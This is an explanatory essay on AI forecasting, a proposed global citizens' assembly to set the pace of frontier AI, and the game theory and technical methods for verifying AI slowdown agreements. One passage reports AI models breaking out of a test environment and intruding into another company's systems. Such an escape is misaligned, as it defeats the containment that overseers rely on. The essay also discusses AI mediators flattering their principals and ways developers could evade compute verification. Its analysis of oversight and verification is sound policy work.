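Forecasts of rare catastrophes are difficult to score, even after the forecast period ends. Suppose one forecaster gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and another gives 20%. If none happens, the outcome fits the first forecast only slightly better, because the forecasters thought it 95% and 80% likely. A single decade is therefore weak evidence about which of them to trust. Prediction markets have the further problem that few people will tie up money for decades on a bet they might not live to collect.

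Organisers can ask forecasters to predict what a panel will later believe, but the results are easy to misread. In one survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of its panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose "rapid", and the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticised the mistake, and a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that the institute then corrected its wording. The two numbers can differ greatly, because a forecaster could be certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and therefore certain that most of the panel would not.

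Short-term forecasting questions can still help with long-term ones if they act as warnings. Forecasters could estimate when an AI system will pass each of the milestones that Cremer and Whittlestone want experts to map, and their accuracy on the early milestones would show how far to trust their forecasts of the later ones. That record would be weaker evidence of how well they can forecast a catastrophe, which depends on how people and institutions respond as well as on what AI can do.

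Disagreement among experts matters as much as their median forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. A minister who hears only the median date for general AI, 2050, might postpone a decision. But the median answers together imply roughly a one-in-five chance of general AI by 2039, which could justify preparing now.

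### Have forecasts changed AI policy?

The Forecasting Research Institute wants its panel to give the AI debate precise, policy-relevant predictions. Its posts about the 2025 and 2026 surveys report the predictions but do not identify a law or rule that changed because of them. Mantic, a British AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The article does not say what the company forecast or whether any decision followed.

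Hedge funds are among the quickest buyers of forecasting tools because they can profit from a better forecast immediately. 80,000 Hours expects markets to produce forecasting tools for trading but sees much less commercial pressure to predict other things. A public body that wanted forecasts about an AI treaty would probably have to pay for them.

Governments may also respond more to events than to probabilities. California, for example, convened its expert panel only after the cyberattacks by AI agents. A forecast of such attacks could have given the state more time, but officials would have had to act on a danger that might never have appeared.

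A government could show that a forecast influenced a decision by publishing its plan, then the forecast, and then an explanation of what the forecast changed. It could also write a law that depends on the forecast, for example one that tightens a cap on AI training whenever a panel's estimate of serious risk rises above 5%. But panel members who wanted a tighter cap would then have a reason to exaggerate the risk, and scoring their accuracy with the Brier score could not deter them if the outcome was decades away.

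Making forecasts may be useful even when nobody acts on them. Harford cites research by Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments reduced political polarisation. Officials who ask an AI system for a probability instead of forecasting themselves would miss that benefit.

### Forethought's sketch for strategic awareness

Forethought has sketched tools for "strategic awareness", or understanding what is happening and what might come next. One would make forecasting as easy as a web search. A user might ask how good British AI will be in two years. The software would turn this into several precise questions, perhaps about benchmark scores or investment. It would look up how often similar things have happened, search for current evidence and estimate probabilities. It would also explain how the precise questions might differ from what the user meant.

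Forethought thinks a basic version is already feasible, and results from the 2026 tournaments support this. The main weakness is that models can fail to detect that a question is unfamiliar and give an overconfident forecast. Forethought therefore wants the software to warn users about subjects on which it has a poor record. Such warnings would help more with a question about next year's chip sales than with one about the first treaty of its kind, for which there is no record.

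A second tool would simulate how a proposed action might play out. The user would describe a situation and an action, such as a one-year cap on AI training. Language models would play the main actors, including governments and companies, and another model, the "game master", would judge the effects of their choices. The software would run the scenario hundreds of times, then report how often each outcome occurred and which choices affected the outcomes most.

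Such a simulation could avoid the problem in the treaty example, because the user can do one set of runs with the treaty and another without it. The comparison would then be between 3.6% and 7.2%. But those figures would be right only if the game master simulated the treaty's effect correctly. If it simulated companies as complying when in reality they would not, every run would contain that error, and more runs would not correct it.

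Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers could test the method on historical events, using models trained only on data from before those events, or compare its short-term results with expert forecasts. These tests might reveal that the game master consistently favours dramatic outcomes, but they could not show that a plausible story about an unprecedented technology was right.

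Forethought's third tool would analyse public information about what companies and governments are doing. If an AI company announced support for a slowdown, the tool could show readers the company's financial interests, its past behaviour and several possible explanations for the announcement. Important evidence would often stay private, and the tool would give companies more reason to be selective about what they disclosed.

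Forethought expects governments and companies to use these tools before the public does, because the tools may need a lot of time and computing power. An organisation would also need someone on the inside willing to risk their reputation on a tool. The richest users might then buy the best foresight and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. 80,000 Hours adds that work on forecasting might make AI systems better at planning, which could be dangerous. Forethought's best guess is that the tools would do more good than harm if many people had access to them, but it says this judgement is worth revisiting.

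## A proposed world citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, proposed a worldwide citizens' assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI. By then many people who build the technology had asked for a slowdown that none of them could bring about alone.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

"We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement published in July, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI. Over 200 AI researchers and economists signed it, including 17 Nobel prizewinners. As Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), it mentioned society only as a beneficiary. Also in July, OpenAI models broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts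 AI models.

More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter urging the US government to back an international slowdown. In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals. According to *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), an opinion piece in Eunews by the campaign group Eumans, he was concerned that the race pushes teams to skip oversight steps.

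On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and that laboratories in democratic countries share safety standards and coordinate with China where possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Within hours OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and made the same pledge. Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right".

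None of them promised to slow down by a stated amount. Altman later stressed that pacing does not mean stopping. Amodei wrote that labs in democratic countries could slow down only as far as America's lead over China allowed, and that the most effective route would be to regulate every American frontier company.

The US government declined to provide it. President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated, and his adviser David Sacks told the laboratories they were free to slow down on their own. China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering and "vicious competition", partly in response to Amodei's wish to keep advanced chips from China. In UDN's *陳冲談AI國際競賽* (2026), the Taiwanese financier Sean Chen sums up Washington's position as inviting each company to brake by itself, and asks which company would do that and let its rivals overtake it.

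### A stag hunt among companies and another among states

Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) starts from the same difficulty. It describes a race between companies inside a race between the United States and China. American laboratories and officials oppose binding rules mainly on the grounds that China will win if America slows down, so ending the race between states would remove the companies' best excuse for racing each other.

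They think both races resemble what game theorists call a stag hunt, after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each hunter could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but if even one does, the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only because he doubts the others will stay. In AI, the stag is development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing ahead.

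If this is right, the hunters need assurance that the others are staying, not a world government to force them to stay. Landemore and Tang think this assurance requires verification and a witness that all parties find credible. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would supply some of the verification. But the laboratories would hire those evaluators and define the risk thresholds they apply, and Landemore and Tang doubt that the evaluators' reports could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the laboratories and national governments.

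### When assurance is enough

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the payoffs. Suppose two laboratories each choose whether to pace or race.

| One laboratory's choice | Its payoff if the rival paces | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 3 |
| Race, if a sole lead is worth more | 5 | 3 |

With the payoffs in the first two rows, both laboratories do best if both pace. A laboratory that expects its rival to pace with probability p has an expected payoff of 4p from pacing and a certain payoff of 3 from racing, so it should pace only if p is at least 75%. If it puts the probability at 60%, the expected payoff from pacing is 2.4, so it races. If a credible report raises its estimate to 80%, that payoff rises to 3.2 and the laboratory paces, even though nobody has threatened it.

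More players make this harder. Suppose a laboratory has four rivals, and the slowdown works only if all of them hold back. The laboratory needs a 75% chance that all four will. If their choices are independent, it has to be about 93% sure of each one, because 0.93⁴ is about 0.75. Being 90% sure of each gives only a 66% chance that all four hold back.

In the third row, racing while the other paces yields 5. A laboratory that is certain its rival will pace gets 4 by pacing and 5 by racing. If the rival races, the laboratory gets 0 by pacing and 3 by racing. Racing is better either way, so a witness who truthfully reports what the rival is doing cannot change the laboratory's best choice. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Landemore and Tang deny that either AI race is a simple case of it.

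A penalty could turn the dilemma back into a stag hunt. If a laboratory lost 2 points for racing alone, its payoff would fall to 3 and the 75% threshold would return. If inspectors caught only half of such breaches, the penalty would have to be 4 points to have the same average effect.

Verification might also make racing less rewarding, even without a formal penalty. Suppose the laboratories choose again every few months, and a rival that detects a breach races from then on. A laboratory that cheats gets 5 in the first round and 3 in every later round, while two laboratories that keep pacing get 4 each per round. The cheating laboratory's total is higher than it would have been under pacing after one round, equal after two and lower after three. This deterrent works only if a one-round head start does not decide the contest. Amodei and others worry that AI systems will increasingly build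 their own successors, and a laboratory that expects this to produce an unbeatable lead may expect the contest to be decided before the third round.

Landemore and Tang treat the AI race as a stag hunt because they think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader. Some of the people whose choices matter most seem to reject this view of the risk. According to Chen, Trump has said that whoever wins the AI race will win outright. A president who believes this is closer to the third row than the second, so a better witness would not be enough to make him slow down. Someone would first have to persuade him that winning is dangerous, or make racing less attractive.

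### How a global consultation might work

A month before the joint essay, Landemore described a global consultation on what people want AI to do and what companies should never let it do. This is a different question from how fast to build it, but the machinery could serve both. Her plan has three tiers, which run at different speeds:

1. AI companies use their own chatbots to question hundreds of millions of people and draft a short statement of what most of them accept. This could take a few months.
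2. People discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Citizens' assemblies meet locally and nationally, combined with referendums where possible. A final global assembly, which the United Nations would convene, then ratifies, amends or replaces the earlier text.

Landemore turns to the companies first because of their reach. More than a billion people a month use ChatGPT, and no government or broadcaster has two-way contact with a comparable share of humanity. She asks the companies' leaders to provide resources for the early stages, and governments to supply the official standing and public money that assemblies need.

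This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the independence that she and Tang ask for in September. A laboratory that writes the questions and whose model condenses the answers has a great deal of influence over what the assembly concludes about laboratories. Landemore concedes that the models are not neutral. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 of them with surveys from 88 countries and found that their values were often more extreme than the average person's. She suggests that having several models argue with each other would leave a record of the positions they dropped. A few laboratories would still control all the models, however.

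Funding the assembly raises a similar problem. If neither laboratories nor governments may influence it, either someone else has to pay or the funders have to give up their leverage. One way to remove that leverage would be to put several years' funding into a trust before the members meet, so that no donor could withdraw money after an unwelcome conclusion.

The lottery needs the same protection. Tang has said that without a credibly neutral convener, people will claim that someone rigged the random selection. To hold the draw in public, as Athens did, an organiser could publish the list of candidates and the selection program, then take the random numbers from an event that nobody controls. Where no neutral convener exists, Tang looks to Community Notes as a model. A world assembly could similarly require a majority in every region to adopt a proposal, but members from any one region could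 then block a slowdown.

The assembly would also need a narrower question than whether to slow AI. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang would let familiar, safe tools such as translation speed up, and would move computing power to them from systems that nobody understands. Ordinary people could reasonably judge where to draw the line between the two, but they would depend on inspectors to establish whether a company had crossed it, because they could not tell from a training log.

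### The Citizens' Track and earlier global assemblies

A separate campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, seeks to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of existing international AI governance. About thirty organisations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, and the British group Connected by Data acts as its interim secretariat. The campaign published a white paper in July 2026, around a series of events in Geneva. On 31 July it sent out recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, with practical steps the UN could take to support a citizens' track.

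The campaign asks for a hearing inside a forum that governments run. This is easier to achieve than an independent assembly, but a country can take part in a dialogue and listen to its citizens without changing its AI policy. The campaign's first practical product is a modest one, a toolkit that communities could use to hold their own assemblies on AI. It held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington in September to design the toolkit.

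Earlier global exercises have mostly shown that such meetings are possible. In 2021 the Global Assembly brought together 100 people chosen by lottery, who presented a non-binding declaration at the COP26 climate conference. In 2022 Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran online discussions about harassment in virtual reality with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries. Landemore regards this as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale. The discussions are limited evidence for an assembly on the pace of AI, because Meta commissioned them about its own product and was free to ignore them.

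A permanent global citizens' assembly has been slow to form. In 2024 Landemore wrote of plans to launch one at the UN's Summit of the Future that September. In March 2025 Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* described one as still being set up, with climate as its first subject. In 2023 Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota had called for randomly chosen citizens to govern AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*.

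### Why would governments and companies obey?

Even well-established assemblies depend on politicians. The parliament of Ostbelgien, Belgium's German-speaking region, set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019, and Brussels regularly convenes 45 residents and 15 members of parliament to develop policies together. Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026) reports that such bodies rely on political institutions for money and standing, and that elected politicians usually decide whether to adopt their proposals. Most of the organisers who spoke to the magazine consider this an advantage, because they want to give people a stronger voice in the political system without dismantling it.

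That defence is more convincing for a city's rubbish collection than for an AI race between two powers. Brussels has a parliament that invited the assembly and can pass the assembly's proposals into law. The world has no such parliament, and the two governments that could do most to slow the race have not invited anyone to judge it. Giving their officials seats, as in Brussels, might win the governments' attention but make the assembly less independent.

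Landemore does not expect a global text to bind anyone in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, but which campaigners cite and governments damage their reputations by flouting. She adds that states and companies that refused to take part could lose diplomatic credibility, as well as access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. In the worked example, these losses would be the penalty for racing.

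It is unclear who would impose them. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so a threat to cut off American companies would have little force unless other countries in the supply chain carried it out together. Landemore admits that many signatories violate the declaration daily. She also says its influence grew over decades, which is far longer than the people calling for a slowdown think they have.

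*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) instead proposes a council whose authority would come from federal purchasing. Its 100 members would be Americans chosen at random for two-year terms and given three months of training. They would pick three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by laboratories, researchers and the public. Federal agencies would buy only models that followed one of the three. A laboratory could refuse, but it would lose government contracts, and perhaps private customers who wanted the same standard.

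Frazier's council would choose rules for behaviour but not for the pace of development, though a government could attach a limit on pace to its contracts in the same way. The council would have leverage because it works inside one state, but for the same reason it would not restrain Chinese laboratories. It would also need the cooperation of a government that has told companies to restrain themselves.

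Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext argues for starting at an even more local level. In the organization's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*, she points to more than 150 cases of local AI governance and says cities and regions often succeed where global efforts stall. A city can decide whether its schools use facial recognition, but it has almost no say over when a company trains its next model.

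### Who could take part freely?

Members chosen by a lottery in which everyone has an equal chance would not all be equally free to speak. If 1,000 seats were filled in proportion to population, about 170 members would come from China and about 40 from the United States. A member from an authoritarian country might reasonably fear reprisals at home for voting against the government's position. If all 170 Chinese members felt they had to oppose a proposal, it would need 501 votes from the other 830, or about 60% of them, to win a majority.

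A secret ballot would help protect members from pressure, since no official could check how each member voted. It would not protect them from retaliation for what they said in discussion, or help people whose government refused to let them attend. American members might also face pressure, from employers or online campaigns, though they would have more legal protection.

The chatbot consultation would miss everyone who does not use a chatbot. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This is a reason to begin with an imperfect process, but the people left out had to live under those rules for generations before they were corrected. Her plan to report results by region is more immediately useful because it would show, for example, any questions on which African and Indian participants put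 development first while Western participants wanted more precaution.

Even a lottery for 10,000 places leaves nearly everyone in the world uninvited, another limit that Tang raised in a conversation with OpenAI published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs. Tang therefore wants other meetings, at every level, where people can gather knowledge for the randomly chosen members to use. The community assemblies that the Citizens' Track is designing could do this if someone carried their conclusions to the members.

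### Would it be too slow?

National assemblies take months to prepare, and a global one would have to recruit members, brief them and translate for them across dozens of languages. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026). Landemore accepts that time may be short, which is why her first tier relies on chatbots. If there is more time, the slower tiers can replace the early draft.

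An assembly can also make decisions before a crisis. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that assemblies set the limits within which officials may act in an emergency, and review afterwards whether officials kept to them. For instance, members might decide in advance that a laboratory must suspend training if its models break into another organisation's systems, and may resume only after outside inspectors approve the repair. Officials could then apply the rule the same day, without waiting for a thousand members to meet.

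Deciding early also risks leaving people with outdated conclusions. *World Citizen Assembly about AI announcement*, a post about an earlier plan for such an assembly, describes a hypothetical world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s, whose conclusions people might have kept citing long after the science had changed. A verdict on AI could go out of date much faster, so an early decision on pace would need an expiry date and a fixed time for members to reconsider it. Any laboratory deciding whether to hold back would then have to judge how its rivals would behave both before and after the expiry date.

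## Tools for negotiating and verifying agreements about AI

A laboratory that is willing to slow down if its rivals do needs terms the rivals will accept and evidence that they are following those terms. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares this situation to nuclear arms control. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) argues that any hope of a slowdown depends on companies sharing information about their progress, and on tools that can check both the information and the companies' conduct.

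### Forethought's sketches for coordination

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools that would use AI to help groups reach and keep agreements. Three apply directly to a deal between AI developers. In automated negotiation, each party briefs an AI delegate, and the delegates bargain through a neutral AI mediator that receives private information without passing it on. A confidential auditor examines one party's records, answers questions both parties have chosen, and then deletes the records. An automated arbitrator settles disputes, and the losing party can appeal to humans. The other three tools would help groups discuss a decision, introduce people who could usefully cooperate, and compare public bodies' claims with their internal records.

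Suppose laboratory A wants laboratory B to postpone a large training run by three months, so that both can test a new safeguard. Neither wants the other to know its plans. With Forethought's tools, the negotiation might go like this:

1. A's managers tell their delegate that the delay is worth $800 million to them. B's managers tell theirs that waiting would cost $400 million, mostly for chips they have already rented. Each delegate reads its company's documents and asks about anything unclear.
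2. The delegates pass these figures to the mediator, which a third party runs.
3. The mediator looks for terms that both sides would accept. It proposes that B start no run above a stated size for three months, and that A pay $600 million, halfway between the two figures.
4. The delegates take the proposal back to the managers and explain what they would have to give up to get more. The managers accept.
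5. During the three months, an AI auditor reads B's schedules, code and chip logs to find out whether B has started a forbidden run. It reports its answer and how confident it is that B gave it full access.
6. If B claims that a suspicious run was only a batch of small experiments, the arbitrator hears the evidence and can order B to return part of the payment.

Each of these would be a narrow tool because people approve the terms, but none would be well understood. Forethought acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet. Nobody knows how to ensure that a delegate serves its managers' real interests instead of telling them what they like to hear. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small matters, such as office temperature, and running automated arbitrators alongside human ones before anyone relies on them.

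The auditor also sees only what B shows it, so B could prepare a false set of records. Forethought proposes, among other research projects, an AI auditor that can detect when its surroundings are counterfeit. Choosing a mediator would also be awkward when the parties are AI companies. A would not trust a mediator built on B's model, and a third laboratory supplying the model might gain or lose from the deal. If the mediator used a model whose weights anyone can download, both sides could at least test it beforehand.

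### Deals that no mediator can secure

A good mediator might find terms that people had missed, but B would still have a reason to lie to it. Suppose the mediator approves a deal whenever A's stated value is higher than B's stated cost, and sets the payment halfway between them. B expects A to state its value honestly and thinks that value is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 billion. If B truthfully reports a cost of $400 million, it has a 60% chance of a deal and an average payment of $550 million, for an expected gain of $90 million. If it claims $600 million, the chance drops to 40%, but the average payment rises to $700 million and the expected gain to $120 million. B will therefore exaggerate, and if A's value is $500 million, this prevents a deal that would have benefited both.

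Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions no bargaining procedure can secure every deal that would benefit both sides. Their theorem concerns one buyer and one seller, each of whom knows only their own valuation. The two valuations are independent and could fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Either party may walk away, and no outsider contributes money.

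More computing power would not help, because the proof covers every possible bargaining procedure. For any procedure, a mediator could ask both parties for their valuations, carry out the strategies that rational parties with those valuations would use, and announce the result. Neither party would gain by lying, since the mediator would already be exaggerating on their behalf as much as was useful. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both parties are honest with a mediator, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no procedure of that kind secures every worthwhile deal.

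They worked out an example in which both valuations are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If 1 stands for $1 billion, the results are:

| | If every worthwhile deal happened | Under the best possible procedure |
|---|---|---|
| When the parties make a deal | The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost | The buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4 |
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 28% |
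| Average gain per negotiation | 1/6, or $167 million | 9/64, or $141 million |
| Share of the possible gains | 100% | 84.4% |

About 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. They are the least valuable ones, so their failure costs only about 16% of the possible gains.

In this example, a simple procedure can do as well as the best possible one, and therefore as well as the most sophisticated AI mediator. Both parties submit sealed prices at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. In one equilibrium of this game, a seller with cost c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. In the laboratories' negotiation, B would ask for $517 million, A would offer $617 million, and they would settle on $567 million. If the delay were worth only $600 million to A, it would offer $483 million and the deal would fail, although any payment between $400 million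 and $600 million would have left both better off.

An outsider could recover the lost deals with a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to average at least $167 million per negotiation, while the recovered gains would average $26 million. That is a bad investment if only the two laboratories' gains count. If the delay also lowered the risk of a disaster for the public, a government might sensibly pay for it. The government could also order B to wait, since the theorem applies only when both parties are free to refuse.

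### What a trusted inspector would change

The theorem assumes that B's cost is private, but an inspector could confirm from B's rental contracts that the delay would cost about $400 million, and B could then no longer claim $600 million. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) prove in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* that parties can reach fully efficient agreements if they can verifiably reveal private information and make binding commitments that depend on each other's.

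DiGiovanni and Clifton also show why parties may refuse an ordinary inspection. In their example, two countries dispute a territory, and one has a stronger army than its rival believes. That country could avert a war by letting the rival inspect its army, but the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point. It refuses, and the countries fight. Similarly, if A's engineers read B's contracts, they would learn about B's future products. DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that reveals a party's information only if the other party's device is also committed to cooperating. They present this as an ideal for future systems and say that current systems cannot do it.

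An inspector who reported only a conclusion would be more practical. Even a rough conclusion could be enough, because the theorem applies only if the possible valuations overlap. If the inspector established that B's cost was between $350 million and $450 million, and that A's value was above $600 million, a fixed payment of $500 million would benefit both whatever the exact figures. But a rental contract is much easier to check than how badly B's managers want to be first. B can still exaggerate its cost if most of it comes from their ambition.

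The losses also shrink or disappear when there are many buyers and sellers, when both parties own a share of what they are trading, or when their private information is correlated, according to work cited in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023). The paper itself shows that parties may do better if they know less. Suppose, in the example with values from 0 to 1, that the buyer knows only whether its value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether its cost is below 2/3. A fixed price of 1/2 then secures 88.9% of the possible gains, and a finer division of the information secures about 97.5%. By this reasoning, laboratories might find it easier to agree on a pause before they know how much their next models will be worth.

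Parties who trust no human inspector could use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer chip that runs an agreed program and keeps its data hidden even from the computer's owner. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a sale in which the seller's AI agent reveals an invention to the buyer's AI agent and the two negotiate inside such an environment. If the agents agree on a price, the invention and the payment change hands. Otherwise, the program deletes everything.

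Such chips have flaws, so the model splits the secret between several providers. If k providers must collude to steal it, each has a probability p of being caught, and the penalty is C, the arrangement is safe for secrets worth up to:

k × C × (1 - (1 - p)^k) / (1 - p)^k

With a 50% chance of detection and a $10 million penalty, a single provider can protect a secret worth up to $10 million. The limit rises to $210 million if three providers would have to collude, and to about $1.55 billion if five would. These figures assume that each provider's risk of detection is independent. A flaw in a chip that all five used could expose the secret at once.

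AVERI, an institute for AI verification, promotes a secure enclave for AI audits, according to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Carly Tryens, writing for AVERI, calls it a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. Demand for such methods may grow soon, because from January 2028 Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits and publish summaries. Tryens objects that such rules call for secure, private audits but hardly explain how to carry them out.

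### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear arms control has produced an unusually clear design for a check that reveals only its result. If a treaty requires a country to dismantle warheads, inspectors must confirm that the warheads are real, but the country will not let them see how the warheads work. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement true without revealing anything else.

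The inspectors first need a reference warhead they are confident is genuine, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. They then test whether another object matches it. A beam of neutrons passes through each object into an array of detectors. On its own this would produce something like an X-ray of the design, so the host country secretly loads each detector with a count beforehand. If a genuine warhead lets about 300 neutrons through to one detector and the agreed total is 1,000, the host loads that detector with 700. Every detector behind a genuine warhead then ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform image that contains no information about the design. A fake that let 450 neutrons through to the same detector would produce a count of about 1,150, which differs from 1,000 by far more than the normal random variation of about 32.

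The host could cheat by loading a set of detectors to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose which set goes behind which object. A set that suits the fake has a 50% chance of ending up behind the genuine warhead, where it gives the wrong total. After five rounds, the chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Members of the team later tested the method with arrangements of metal cubes in place of warheads.

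Verification of AI agreements could use the same principle but not the same device, because there is no genuine reference to compare a new training run with. The developer can also copy, alter or delete the software in seconds. Most proposals therefore start from the hardware, which is much harder to hide.

### What inspectors could check in AI development

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer's declared computing follows the rules, and that the developer is not doing undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes ordinary research.

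**Chips.** As *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains, an agreement could set a threshold for computing power, measured in total operations or operations per second, and require inspectors to account for all computing above it. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would take about 290 days to complete 10^26 operations. Inspectors could use trade records to find out who bought the chips. To check where a chip is, they could send it a message and time the reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away.

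Inspectors can visit a data centre and count the machines, or look for unknown sites in satellite images. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway between a data centre and the outside world. It would record the time and a hash of all traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but does not reveal them. If inspectors later asked, the developer would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded hashes. Someone could bypass the gateway by carrying a disk out of the building, so guards would have to control that too.

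**Power use.** A busy chip uses more electricity than an idle one, so meters can help inspectors estimate how much computing took place. But if the estimate for a data centre with 100,000 chips is accurate only to within 10%, the owner could hide work equivalent to 10,000 chips running continuously. At the speed above, that is about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year, enough for a secret run above a limit of 10^26.

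**Training records.** A developer could save a copy of its model at regular intervals, along with the code and data used between copies. Inspectors would repeat a random selection of the training steps from one copy to the next, on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the steps, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. For a run with 10,000 steps, that is 0.6% of the work. However, a developer might design code and data that pass the test while hiding something else, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

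Employees are another source of evidence. Inspectors could interview them, governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies could gather information without the other side's permission. If each method independently had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, together they would detect 87.5% of violations. But a developer with a very loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes. If those two always failed together, all three would detect only 75%.

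### Which methods are ready?

Reviews from 2025 and 2026 broadly agree on which methods governments could use soon and which exist mainly as designs.

| Method | Readiness | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now | The host must admit inspectors, who may see secrets |
| Power monitoring | Available now | Does not show what the chips are computing |
| Trade data and export controls | Available now | Chips can change hands after delivery |
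| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Precedents exist | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Timing a chip's replies to locate it | Near-term in software, research stage in hardware | Shows where a chip is, but not what it is doing |
| Network taps and gateways | Mostly designs | Both sides must be able to trust the devices |
| Proof of training from records | Research stage | Developers might falsify the evidence |
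| Metering built into chips | Research stage | Present chips may not withstand attacks by states |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms and concludes that the ones most needed to verify a treaty are still in research and development, such as on-chip metering, proof of training and hardware switches that could turn chips off. The methods available now mostly monitor activity or support administrative rules, and a method can count as available without having been tested against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts for their working paper, say many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They expect developers could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress.

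*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It says many agreements could probably be verified even if governments need verification very soon, provided they have the political will and the monitored countries cooperate to some extent. Both assessments can be right. Governments that badly wanted an agreement could gather chips in a few known places and let inspectors in, but those unwilling to expose their laboratories to foreign inspectors would have to wait for devices that protect secrets, which are the least ready.

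*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a possible arrangement in which data centres would contain simple devices built only for verification, and a separate data centre that both sides had checked would analyse the sensitive records privately. According to the report, detailed rules for mobile devices that run AI, such as weapons, would likely face severe political obstacles. These devices are much harder to inspect than a large building.

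The costs depend on how much existing hardware has to change. Sensors and some network taps could be added to chips already in use, but the strongest taps would need redesigned equipment, and insecure chips might need replacing. Replacing 100,000 chips at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion. Repeating parts of training also requires a trusted computer cluster. Forethought doubts that companies will pay for confidential monitoring on their own, because it needs large upfront investments and many of the benefits go to others. It wants governments and philanthropists to fund it.

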